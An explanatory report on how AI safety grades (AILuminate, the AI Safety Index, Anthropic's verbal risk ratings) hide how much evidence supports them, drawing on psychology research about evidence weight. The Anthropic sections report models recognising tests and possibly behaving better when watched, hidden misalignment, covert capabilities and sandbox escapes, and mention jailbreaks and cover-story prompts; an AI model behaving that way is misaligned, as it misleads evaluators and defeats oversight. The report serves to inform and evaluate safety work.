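# How to Tell Non-Expert Readers How Much Evidence Supports an AI Safety Grade

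## What AI safety grades are and what evidential weight means

An AI safety grade is a letter, word or short verdict that sums up someone's judgment of how safe an AI system or the company behind it is. A chatbot may get "Very Good", a developer a C+, and a whole category of toys "Unacceptable". Grades exist because the material they are based on is long and technical, and few people who have to pick a chatbot for a school or file a news story by the evening will work through it. They read the grade instead, which rarely comes with any indication of how much testing produced it or how good the testing was.

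### Who issues grades and who reads them

Some grades come from organizations that run benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with rules for marking the answers, used to test different systems. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a chatbot benchmark called AILuminate. Its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists fifteen systems with a grade for each, on a scale from "Poor" to "Excellent".

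Campaign groups also issue grades, and may grade companies instead of products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, gives school-style letter grades to nine AI developers. Rating organisations write for a particular audience. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessments* are reviews for parents and teachers, which the organisation likens to "nutrition" labels. One of them, *AI Toys* (2026), opens with an overall risk rating of "Unacceptable". *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025), written on behalf of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, introduced one-page report cards for corporate security teams. Each card gives a model a letter from A to F.

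Developers also rate their own models, using short verdicts such as "low" risk. They usually publish these verdicts in or alongside a model card, a document describing the model's uses, test results and limits. For recent models, these documents are much longer, and developers tend to call them system cards.

AI safety grades have many kinds of readers. MLCommons says its benchmarks should help purchasers, standards bodies and policymakers. Sima had in mind the security chief who must approve a model while engineers wait. In the trade press, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* advised buyers to use the index more for judging how a vendor governs itself than for ranking products. Common Sense Media says its ratings "help families keep up". Journalists report grades to the general public. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026),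 for example, reported a C+ for Anthropic, a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

Legislators also read AI safety grades. In 2025, according to Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators*, Common Sense Media rated companion chatbots (programs that act as a friend or lover) "unacceptable" for minors and urged US states to bar under-18s from using them.

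Issuers derive most grades from a measured number, called a score. On a benchmark, the score is typically the share of responses that broke the rules; elsewhere it may be an average of reviewers' marks. Converting a score into a grade always loses information. In the 2026 index, OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 out of a possible 4.3, and both got a C. An issuer can easily restore this detail by printing the score beside the letter, as the Future of Life Institute does. But neither the letter nor the score shows how much evidence supports the grade.

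### Two chatbots with the same letter

Suppose a testing body puts 100 hazardous prompts to one chatbot and 10,000 to another. It counts violations, which are responses it judges to break the test's rules, such as instructions for building a weapon. It finds one violation from the first chatbot and 100 from the second, so both score 1% and get the same letter grade.

The second chatbot's score deserves much more confidence than the first's. One more violation would have raised the first chatbot's score from 1% to 2%, but the second's only from 1.00% to 1.01%. The first score also depends more on luck. If the prompts are a random sample of the kind of request at issue, a chatbot that breaks the rules 3% of the time has about a one in five chance of committing at most one violation in 100 prompts. It would almost never commit 100 or fewer in 10,000.

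Statisticians usually report this sort of doubt as a 95% interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The interval runs from less than 0.1% to about 5.4% for the first chatbot, and from 0.8% to 1.2% for the second. A buyer who sees identical letter grades, or even identical scores, cannot tell that one of these products might be five times worse than its score.

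The two chatbots differ in evidential weight, which is how much good evidence supports a grade, whatever the grade is. The idea comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who called it the weight of an argument in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Keynes argued that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion but always adds weight, because the conclusion then rests on more evidence. He described weight metaphorically as the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability as the difference between them.

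Keynes illustrated the point with balls in an urn. In one case, we know that the urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls. In the other, we don't know the proportions, and any ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but it has more weight in the first because we know more about the urn.

Keynes warned that the weights of different bodies of evidence often cannot be compared, and this applies to AI grades. A test with 10,000 prompts clearly carries more weight than one with 100 if it includes the same 100. But Keynes offered no general rule that would settle whether 10,000 single questions in English outweigh 500 long conversations in five languages. Anyone who ranks the evidence behind AI grades on a single scale from weak to strong is therefore making some of the placements by judgement.

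More evidence usually narrows the range, but it can also widen it, so a narrow range is not the same as greater weight. For example, a tester who has tried a chatbot only in English may be fairly sure that its violation rate is 1%. If new tests in Hindi then find a rate of 6%, the tester has more evidence but is less sure what rate the next customer will meet.

Keynes doubted that the theory had much practical significance because he could not think of a clear case in which a decision should depend on weight. The choice between the two chatbots looks like such a case. A school that cannot tolerate a violation rate above 2% has good reason to choose the second one, or to ask for more tests of the first. Keynes did accept that when we know little and could learn more, it is often best to do so.

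### Direct and indirect uncertainty

A wide interval expresses only one kind of doubt about a score. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), a review of how people in many fields convey uncertainty, distinguishes between direct and indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is doubt about a fact, number or hypothesis itself. Communicators can often express doubt about a number as a range. Indirect uncertainty is doubt about the quality of the evidence behind the number, which they usually convey through a list of caveats or a rating such as "high quality".

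Van der Bles and colleagues give a courtroom example in which a forensic expert testifies that the chance of a random person matching the DNA from a crime scene is 1 in 10 million. That figure bears directly on how strongly the DNA implicates the accused. A defence lawyer who asks how large the DNA database was, or whether somebody contaminated the sample, is raising indirect uncertainty. The lawyer is questioning how much the jury should trust the figure, without proposing a different one.

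For an AI grade, the 95% interval around a 1% score expresses direct uncertainty. Indirect uncertainty includes doubts the interval doesn't measure, such as whether the testers recognised violations and whether the test prompts resemble what real users type. An interval computed from 10,000 badly chosen prompts will be narrow but may still be centred on the wrong value. Van der Bles and colleagues likewise note that in surveys that estimate migration, a statistician can calculate the sampling error, but the error from unrepresentative samples or inaccurate answers is harder to quantify and possibly larger.

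So evidential weight covers both kinds of doubt, and a reader needs to hear about both. Van der Bles and colleagues quote a medical review that reports both in one line. It estimated that immunotherapy after surgery or radiotherapy cut patients' risk of dying over a given period by 6%, with a 95% interval from a 17% cut to a 6% increase, and it rated the evidence "high-quality". The reader learns that the treatment may have no effect and that the studies behind the estimate were sound.

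The term "high-quality" in that line is an evidence rating, which shows how strong the evidence is, separately from how good or safe the product is. Issuers who combine the two in one label risk confusing readers. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "Carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence of a link is equally convincing for both. The category doesn't show how large the danger is, and van der Bles and colleagues report that this has caused considerable public confusion. AI grades have the opposite problem because they rank the danger but leave out the strength of the evidence.

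### How the evidence behind a grade can be thin

The most obvious weakness is too few tests, and issuers differ widely in how many they run. MLCommons keeps 12,000 private prompts per language for its official AILuminate test. The report cards that Sima announced are based on more than 1,000 prompts for reliability and 200 adversarial prompts, which testers write to provoke bad behaviour, along with document reviews. Both issuers use the same kind of short label, so readers can't tell from the label how much testing was done.

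Faulty scoring is harder to spot. Nobody can read every response to thousands of prompts, so large benchmarks rely on an automatic evaluator, an AI system that decides whether each response is a violation. Evaluators make mistakes, and adding prompts does not correct a consistent one. If the evaluator misses half of all violations, a chatbot with a true violation rate of 2% will score about 1% however many prompts are used, and more prompts will narrow the interval around the wrong figure. On its results pages, MLCommons lists evaluator errors among the sources of "substantial uncertainty" in its benchmark. It also mentions noise from automatic evaluation where the criteria are subjective.

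A test can also become too easy to be informative. On a saturated test, the best systems all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The Future of Life Institute observed in July 2026 that advanced systems were increasingly saturating capability tests, and safety tests can become saturated too. A top score on a saturated test is still evidence that a system meets a low standard, but it is poor evidence that the system is safer than its rivals.

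Tests can also have coverage gaps, which are hazards, languages, types of user or ways of use that they leave out. AILuminate's general chat test gives a model one artificial prompt at a time, so it cannot detect harm that builds over a long conversation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap in ways of use. Several leading models had earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under standard use, but the safety performance of every model tested fell when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its safeguards. The original grades were not wrong, but they covered fewer ways of use than many readers would have assumed.

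Where the grade concerns a company, the gap may be one that the company itself created. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it relies mainly on public information and finds it difficult to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. An F might mean that a company does little about safety, or that it does more than outsiders can see. (The index also grades openness, so silence earns some of the F on its own account.)

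### Why it matters in both directions

Readers may over-trust a grade, relying on it more than its evidence warrants. A parent might see a reassuring word and let a child use a chatbot that testers tried only on adults' questions. A purchasing officer might prefer an A to a B when the difference is due to chance. Readers do not seem to become more suspicious when information about the evidence is missing. In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) showed people a COVID-19 statistic. Those who saw nothing about the quality of the evidence responded much like those who read that it was high.

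Distrusting every grade is the opposite mistake, and it gets less attention but may do as much harm. Someone who learns that many grades rest on little evidence may dismiss them all, including a poor grade based on thousands of careful tests. A company with a poor grade has a strong incentive to encourage this, and outsiders have trouble rebutting it as long as well-supported and poorly supported grades look alike on the page.

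A small test can still support a strong grade, because the amount of evidence a grade needs depends on what it claims. Common Sense Media's "unacceptable" rating for companion chatbots drew on assessments of three apps by testers posing as teenagers, Pluribus News reported. Three apps are too few to show how often such products do harm, or to support a claim about every product on the market. They are enough to show that teenagers can easily get sexual conversation or dangerous advice from popular apps, since a handful of clear cases proves that something can happen. A good grade claims that harm hardly ever happens, which takes far more testing to show. Legislators considering a ban and parents deciding whether to allow an app need to know which of these claims the tests support, and they can't learn that from the word "unacceptable" alone.

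## How published AI safety grades are produced

Issuers usually know a good deal about how strong their evidence is, but much of that information is lost between the raw results and the label. The stage at which it is lost depends on the issuer's method. MLCommons uses machines to count bad answers, the Future of Life Institute averages experts' opinions, and Anthropic uses argument to reach a judgment about its own Claude models.

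### AILuminate: 12,000 prompts and one word

MLCommons starts with a set of written rules. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0 of the benchmark, lists twelve hazards, ranging from violent crime and weapons of mass destruction to defamation and unqualified professional advice, and defines what a chatbot may and may not write for each. A chatbot may describe a violent crime, for example, but may not encourage or enable one. Some rules concern the form of a response more than its harm. Medical, legal, financial or electoral advice without a disclaimer counts as a violation, even if the advice is correct.

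MLCommons bought the official test's 12,000 prompts from three suppliers, 1,000 for each hazard. It keeps them secret so that developers cannot train for them. The prompts imitate two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user: one who asks outright for something hazardous, and one who knows a little about how chatbots refuse and adds a cover story, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. They do not imitate expert attackers, who would adapt each attempt to the chatbot's last reply.

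The chatbot answers every prompt, and a panel of AI models classifies each answer as a violation or not. MLCommons trained some of these models on answers that people had already labelled by majority vote, with three raters per answer. It uses several models because a single one might be biased towards chatbots from its own developer. It does not disclose which models it uses or how it combines their results, because a developer who knew could build the same filter into a chatbot and get a perfect score without making it perfectly safe. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the panel's judgements.

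The score is the percentage of answers that the panel marks as violations, and every violation counts the same, however severe. A chatbot that gives sixty stock tips without a disclaimer scores 0.5%, and so does one that gives sixty recipes for nerve gas. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each hazard, which would distinguish these two chatbots. Ghosh and colleagues mention a graded scale of severity as a possible improvement.

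MLCommons then compares the score with that of a reference system. The reference is the model with the second-lowest violation rate among fairly small models (under 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) that anyone can download. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold. The other four depend on the ratio between the chatbot's score and the reference's. The last two columns below show how the rules would work for two invented references.

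| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 answers if the reference has 120 | Violations if the reference has 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% of answers or fewer | 0–12 | 0–12 |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | 13–60 | 13–30 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 61–179 | 31–89 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference | 180–359 | 90–179 |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more | 360 or more | 180 or more |

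A chatbot with 100 violations is "Good" against the first reference and "Fair" against the second, though its answers are the same. Something similar could happen with real systems. Gemma 2 9b, a Google model small and open enough to qualify as a reference, earned "Very Good" in the English results. By MLCommons' definition, its reference was therefore the runner-up among the small models, which had at least twice Gemma's violation rate. If the runner-up had matched Gemma's rate, Gemma would have been graded "Good" for the same answers.

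Ghosh and colleagues want the standard to rise in this way as small models improve. A rising standard gives developers a reason to keep improving their models, but it also means that "Good" may stand for different violation rates in different years. MLCommons tries to limit the confusion by requiring developers who advertise a result to give the benchmark's version number and to label results from retired versions as obsolete.

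### An error band wider than a grade

Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help non-technical people make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. Peter Mattson, one of the project's three chairs, described the aim in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) as grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with".

Yet Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that the error band around a result can span several grades. The band runs from the lowest to the highest score that the panel's known error rates would allow. It covers only the panel's mistakes, which the researchers believe are the largest source of error. It leaves out the chance involved in which prompts were in the test and the fact that chatbots tend to answer the same prompt differently on different days, so the full uncertainty is probably larger.

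Ghosh and colleagues point out that the panel mostly errs by marking harmless answers as violations. This inflates the reference's score as well as the chatbot's, so much of the error cancels out in the ratio, as long as the panel misjudges both systems to a similar extent. If a chatbot refuses in an unusual style, the panel might wrongly mark its answers as violations more often than the reference's, which would make its ratio worse. A buyer deciding whether to buy a chatbot can't tell whether a more accurate panel would have changed its grade from "Good" to "Fair".

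MLCommons' results tables showed each system's grade without its score or error band. In September 2025, the English table had three columns, for the system's name, its grade and a link to a detailed report. The French table had the same columns in the January 2026 version, under an introduction that still described the test as English. The text around the tables states some limits, including the general warning about uncertainty and the kinds of user that the prompts imitate. MLCommons also explains each grade as a multiple of the reference, but readers can't work out from a multiple alone how often the chatbot breaks the rules. They also can't see which grades are close to a boundary.

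MLCommons was more cautious with its Chinese test. In May 2026 it published results from a demonstration version without naming the systems, because the benchmark was still under development. Removing the names is a blunt way to mark weak evidence, but it prevents readers from choosing a chatbot based on a provisional grade.

The consortium has also been unusually open about its own weaknesses. The developers of AILuminate's predecessor listed flaws that could give people a false sense of safety. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes BenchRisk, a method inspired by that list for scoring how far people can rely on a benchmark. An appendix to the AILuminate paper lists possible flaws, remedies for them, and which remedies MLCommons had adopted. One remedy it had not adopted was to state prominently that the benchmark covers only a small part of what users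 might type.

### The AI Safety Index: 37 indicators and one letter

The Future of Life Institute grades companies, so it relies mostly on documents and policies. The Summer 2026 edition of its index has 37 indicators in six domains, with four to ten indicators in each. The domain on existential safety, which covers preparations for AI that might threaten humanity's survival, has four, and the one on how openly a company shares information has ten. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, so reviewers had less information about the other four.

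Seven reviewers graded the companies. The institute sets no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters. The institute then averages the reviewers' grades into a score and keeps the individual grades confidential. Reviewers may well be franker about powerful companies that way, but readers cannot see how far they agreed. A company would average 2.0, a C, if all seven reviewers gave it a C, or if three gave it an A, one a C and three an F. The institute could show the difference by publishing the highest and lowest grade for each company without naming the reviewers.

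The last step turns the score into a letter. On the Future of Life Institute's scale, a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7. All nine published letters are consistent with giving each company the highest letter whose value does not exceed its score.

| Company | Score | Letter | Score needed for the next letter | Weakest and strongest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.7 | D+ to B+ |
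| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.3 | D+ to B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.3 | D to B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.7 | F to C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 1.0 | F to C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 1.0 | F to C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.7 | F to D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.7 | F to D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.7 | F to D- |

Google DeepMind cleared the cutoff for a C by 0.01, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The institute seems to have had trouble with the C+ cutoff, because it described OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+ in the text of its results. Rounding to the nearest letter would give OpenAI a C+, but it would also have raised Anthropic to a B-.

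Five of the nine scores lie within 0.05 of a grade boundary. If one of the seven reviewers had marked OpenAI a step higher in every domain, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and its letter grade would have changed. A one-letter difference between neighbours in the table is therefore weak evidence that reviewers saw a real difference between the companies. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is stronger evidence, because no plausible change in one reviewer's marks would close it.

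Small differences also distort the trend. The institute printed a downward arrow beside OpenAI's grade, which had been a C+ in the winter edition. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition, however, OpenAI had a C with a score of 2.10. A reader who follows the letters sees a company that improved and then slipped back, and misses that it scored 0.18 higher than a year before. (The institute changes its indicators between editions, so even the scores are only roughly comparable.)

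Most of this analysis depends on the scores, domain grades and conversion scale that the Future of Life Institute publishes. The domain grades are especially useful to readers with a particular concern. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, so the average would mislead someone who cares mainly about existential safety. The index's web page is less helpful than its printable summary because it describes a scale of whole letters only, with a C worth 2.0 and a B worth 3.0, so readers can't tell from it why a 2.66 is a C+.

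### Anthropic's "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as a single model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Mythos. In the system card published with the release, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, was still "low".

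This word rests on an argument rather than a violation rate or average, and the system card gives only part of that argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, calls the card's section on alignment risk a "delta" because it states only what has changed since an earlier assessment. That assessment is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which concentrates on the older Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Readers of the November verdict are therefore relying on an updated argument about other models.

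The argument in the Risk Report has eight main claims, most of them with a verdict in words. Anthropic considers it "unlikely", for instance, that its models have strong covert capabilities, and "very unlikely" that they have severe misalignment that nobody has noticed and that affects everything they do. It supports the second claim with four lines of evidence:

- experience with its earlier models
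- experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong
- the way it trained the models in question
- the results of its alignment tests

Each of the four lines of evidence on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", but only if they are reasonably independent. If all four rely on the same mistaken assumption, such as that a misaligned model would show signs of misalignment in testing, they are hardly stronger together than separately.

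Anthropic lists that danger among the limitations of its argument. It concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, may be better at acting covertly, and might change suddenly in ability as they grow. A reader who sees only the word "low" doesn't learn about these doubts over the quality of the evidence.

The system card for Mythos 5.2 gives figures for one of these doubts, how often the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. cheema (2026) quotes them in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic had investigators examine the model's internal workings during automated tests of its behaviour, and a judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema credits Anthropic with acknowledging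 that this reduces its confidence, but objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without suspecting a test. The objection is a good one. If the model behaves the same either way, the 43% matters little, but if it behaves better when it suspects a test, the tests overstate its safety by an unknown amount.

Mowshowitz, an outsider who has read the evidence, tentatively agrees with the "low" verdict but complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then settles its risk categories by "vibes". He adds that the resulting decisions are usually good. An informed judgement can be right without a formula, but other people cannot retrace it step by step, as they could retrace an AILuminate grade from its violation counts.

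### When lower confidence changes the label

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", a qualification that shows how coarse the scale is. In August, it raised the rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after the company disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the "low" rating and referred readers to the August report for the reasons.

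So this label carries some information about the evidence, but readers cannot work out what it is. Someone who is less sure that a model is safe should put the chance of harm somewhat higher, and in that sense Anthropic was right to change the word. But "low" could equally mean that the company had good evidence of a slightly greater danger. Uncertainty calls for better tests, while a greater danger calls for better safeguards.

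Anthropic also treated its own doubts inconsistently, since weaker evidence changed its rating for one risk but not for another in the same report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report for security professionals, points out that the rating for the second risk, AI systems automating AI research, stayed at "low" although the company was noticeably less confident in it. Anthropic's best tests for that risk had become saturated.

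Errors in verbal ratings are also easy to miss. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 because its executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body had "very low". A misprinted percentage might have clashed with the figures around it, but "low" looked plausible, and most readers would see only the summary.

Anthropic deserves credit for how much it publishes. It states in the Mythos 5.1 card that it ran most of the tests itself, so readers know that few of the results are independent. The card also reports that a version of the model without the usual safeguards scored high enough on a test of running influence campaigns to suggest a serious capability for manipulation. Anthropic classified this result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Few issuers of safety grades have a category for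 poor evidence, and using one here was more informative than giving a confident "low" or "high".

Anthropic has also let outsiders examine how well its evidence supports a verdict. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's February 2026 argument that the risk from automated research was "very low", with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported that verdict. METR was judging the argument, so the risk could still have been very low.

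### What news reports kept and dropped

Most people see these grades in news reports, which leave out some of the remaining detail. How much they leave out depends on the reporter, as coverage of the AI Safety Index shows. eWeek printed the leading companies' scores beside the letters and warned that they did not certify how safely any particular model performs. Axios gave letters and ranks, and reported that Meta had risen to fourth place and xAI had fallen to seventh. Ranks discard even more detail than letters do, because they hide the size of the gaps between scores. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose scores differ by 0.01, are one place apart, and so are Google DeepMind and Meta, whose scores differ by 0.69.

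When AILuminate launched, AIwire reported that the benchmark had limitations and covered only English. A reporter can say that in one sentence without statistics, but an error band that spans several grades is harder to explain, and even harder to apply to a particular chatbot when the results table does not show it.

Two news outlets covered Anthropic's August report differently. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the move from "very low" to "low" and linked it to the cybersecurity incidents. Its headline presented the change as a rise in risk, whereas Anthropic had explained it as a rise in uncertainty. Benzinga (2026) focused on automated research, reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence, and explained that saturated tests no longer captured the models' improvement. Nothing in the report was too technical for a general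 news story, though Benzinga needed a paragraph to explain it.

When Mythos 5.2 came out in November, the risk rating was not the main news. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, opened with a three-point summary covering improvements and speed, pricing, and access. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, highlighted a specific finding rather than the overall rating. In controlled tests, the model was less likely to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. This is arguably more useful to a security team than a rating of "low", because it identifies a behaviour and the conditions under which Anthropic measured it.

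The verdict reached buyers through TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory. TrustList repeated Anthropic's statement that the risk remained low but left out the figure on test awareness. It also told buyers to read the system card and noted that the statements were "the company's own assessment". From that note, a buyer can learn that the company selling the model also graded it, but not how good the evidence is.

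## How people read a grade when no evidence is shown

A buyer who sees the grade "low" in a software directory acts on some assumption about the evidence behind it, even without thinking about evidence. Psychologists have studied such assumptions using coins, health advice and online reviews. Most of their findings suggest that people form an impression from the result itself and adjust it too little for the amount of evidence.

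### Three heads in three spins

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that people attend too much to the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it is, and too little to its weight, which is how much of it there is or how credible its source is. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force, gives the example of a letter of recommendation, whose readers respond to how warmly the writer praises the candidate and neglect how credible the writer is.

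An earlier report with the same title, Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), includes a draft of the paper with its experiments. In one experiment, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without knowing whether it favoured heads or tails. They read the results of twelve sets of spins, all with more heads than tails, and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student with the most accurate answers would win $20.

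If the coin is equally likely to favour either side, the right answer depends only on how many more heads than tails there are. A coin that favours heads lands heads with probability 0.6, and one that favours tails lands heads with probability 0.4. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Three heads in three spins give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. Ten heads and seven tails give the same odds, because the seven tails cancel seven heads. Yet the students' median answer was 85% for three heads in three spins and only 59.5% for ten heads in seventeen spins.

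| Result | Share of heads | Correct probability that the coin favours heads | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 heads in 3 spins | 67% | 60% | 63% |
| 9 heads in 17 | 53% | 60% | 54.5% |
| 3 heads in 3 | 100% | 77% | 85% |
| 10 heads in 17 | 59% | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 heads in 5 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 11 heads in 17 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 heads in 33 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The students' answers followed the share of heads much more closely than they followed the correct probability. In nine of the twelve sets, the median answer was within 2.5 points of the share of heads. Many students seem to have reported that percentage as their confidence, going slightly lower when it was 100%.

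As a result, the students were too sure after short runs of heads and not nearly sure enough after long, mixed sequences. Someone who read AI test results in the same way would be too impressed by a chatbot with no violations in 20 prompts. A chatbot that breaks the rules 3% of the time has a better than even chance of doing that well. They would also underrate a small difference in a large test, such as 120 violations against 180 in 12,000 prompts, which would rarely arise by chance.

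Griffin and Tversky found a related mistake when they asked 50 students to tell two types of foreign coin apart. One type landed heads 60% of the time. The other landed heads 50% of the time in one version of the task and 25% in another. After nine heads in twelve spins, the correct probability that the coin was the 60% type was 72% in the first version and 99.8% in the second. The students' median answers were 75% and 80%. They apparently considered how well the result fitted the 60% coin and hardly thought about how well it fitted the other type. People make the same mistake with an AI grade if they take a high score as a sign of safety without asking whether an unsafe system would have scored just as high.

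### The same bias with real money

The coin experiment is weak evidence because it involved only sixteen students guessing about imaginary coins. Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Information Characteristics and Errors in Expectations*, repeated it using dice with 111 people at Durham University, who earned about £24 on average. The researchers had two cups of ten-sided dice. The dice in one cup had six white and four blue sides, and the dice in the other had four white and six blue. The researchers secretly picked a cup, rolled its dice and announced how many had landed on each colour. Participants then bet on which cup it was at 19 different odds, and the researchers inferred from the bets how sure each person was.

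The bias appeared again but was much smaller. In Griffin and Tversky's results, people's confidence was on average 20.6 points higher after a small, extreme sample than after a sample of 17 that supported the same conclusion equally well. Antoniou and colleagues found a gap of about 12 points, which fell to 6.1 after they corrected for people's attitudes to risk. Cautious people prefer to bet on the more likely outcome even when it pays badly, which makes them look surer than they are.

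The correction also removed the overconfidence. When three out of three dice showed the same colour, participants put the probability at about 68%, but the correct figure was 77%. When ten out of seventeen did, which supports the same answer equally well, they put it at 60%. They were too cautious in both cases, but more so with the larger sample.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) did find overconfidence. Participants read too much into weak clues, which were right between 50% and 60% of the time, and too little into strong ones, which were right at least 70% of the time. Both errors shrank with experience during the experiment. Readers of AI grades have little chance to learn this way because they seldom find out whether a grade was right. The two studies differ on whether people trust weak evidence too much, but in both, people's confidence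 varied too little with the quality of the evidence.

People may weigh evidence better when making a choice than when rating their confidence. In *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, Kvam and Pleskac (2014) gave people two simple perceptual tasks. Response times suggest that participants treated strength and weight about equally when making a decision, but they overemphasised strength when rating their confidence. A purchasing officer choosing between two chatbots might therefore make a smaller error than one telling a manager how safe a single chatbot is. But the participants saw the evidence as it came in, while the purchasing officer may have only two letter grades to compare.

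### What readers assume about unmarked evidence

In the coin and dice experiments, everyone knew how large each sample was. Someone reading a safety grade usually doesn't, and has to make an assumption. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) tested what people assume, using two randomised online experiments with 2,140 US adults.

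The researchers adapted an infographic that the medical journal *The Lancet* produced in June 2020. It showed that eye protection reduced the chance of catching or passing on COVID-19 from 16% to 5.5%, with the certainty of that evidence marked "low". They chose eye protection because Americans were already arguing about face masks and distancing, and people with firm opinions might have reacted to the subject more than to the label.

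The first experiment, with 949 people, compared "high" with "low". People who saw "low" found the information less trustworthy, thought eye protection less effective and were less inclined to wear it. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trustworthiness was 4.11 for "low" and 4.74 for "high".

Half of the participants read about the "quality" of the evidence and half about its "certainty". The choice of word made no detectable difference to any of the three answers, and average trustworthiness was 4.43 with both. People found "quality" slightly easier to understand. Which word is used seems to matter much less than whether it is paired with "high" or "low".

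The second experiment, with 1,191 people, added a version with no statement about the evidence.

| Average answer, from 1 to 7 | Marked "low" | Unmarked | Marked "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How trustworthy is the information? | 4.07 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| How effective is eye protection? | 4.11 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| How likely are you to wear it? | 3.48 | 3.55 | 3.72 |

A "low" mark reduced perceived trustworthiness by 0.25 standard deviations (d = 0.25) and perceived effectiveness by 0.19, compared with no mark. These are small effects. The average person who saw no mark reported more trust than roughly 60% of those who saw "low". The differences between "high" and no mark were small enough to be due to chance. Schneider and colleagues concluded that people respond to unmarked evidence as if it were high quality, and they found much the same in a later study of another COVID-19 statistic.

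That conclusion is a little too strong. The unmarked averages for trustworthiness and effectiveness are about two-thirds of the way from "low" to "high", and failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The 95% interval for the gap in trustworthiness between "high" and no mark runs from about zero to 0.42 points, so the gap could be as large as the one between no mark and "low". Schneider and colleagues also suggest that people may instead assume middling evidence and react more strongly to "low" than to "high" because bad news affects them more than good news.

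On both explanations, leaving out the rating helps an issuer with weak evidence, while including it does little for an issuer with strong evidence. If AI grades work the same way, issuers have little commercial reason to say how good their evidence is, and a buyer should not take a missing rating as a sign that the evidence is good.

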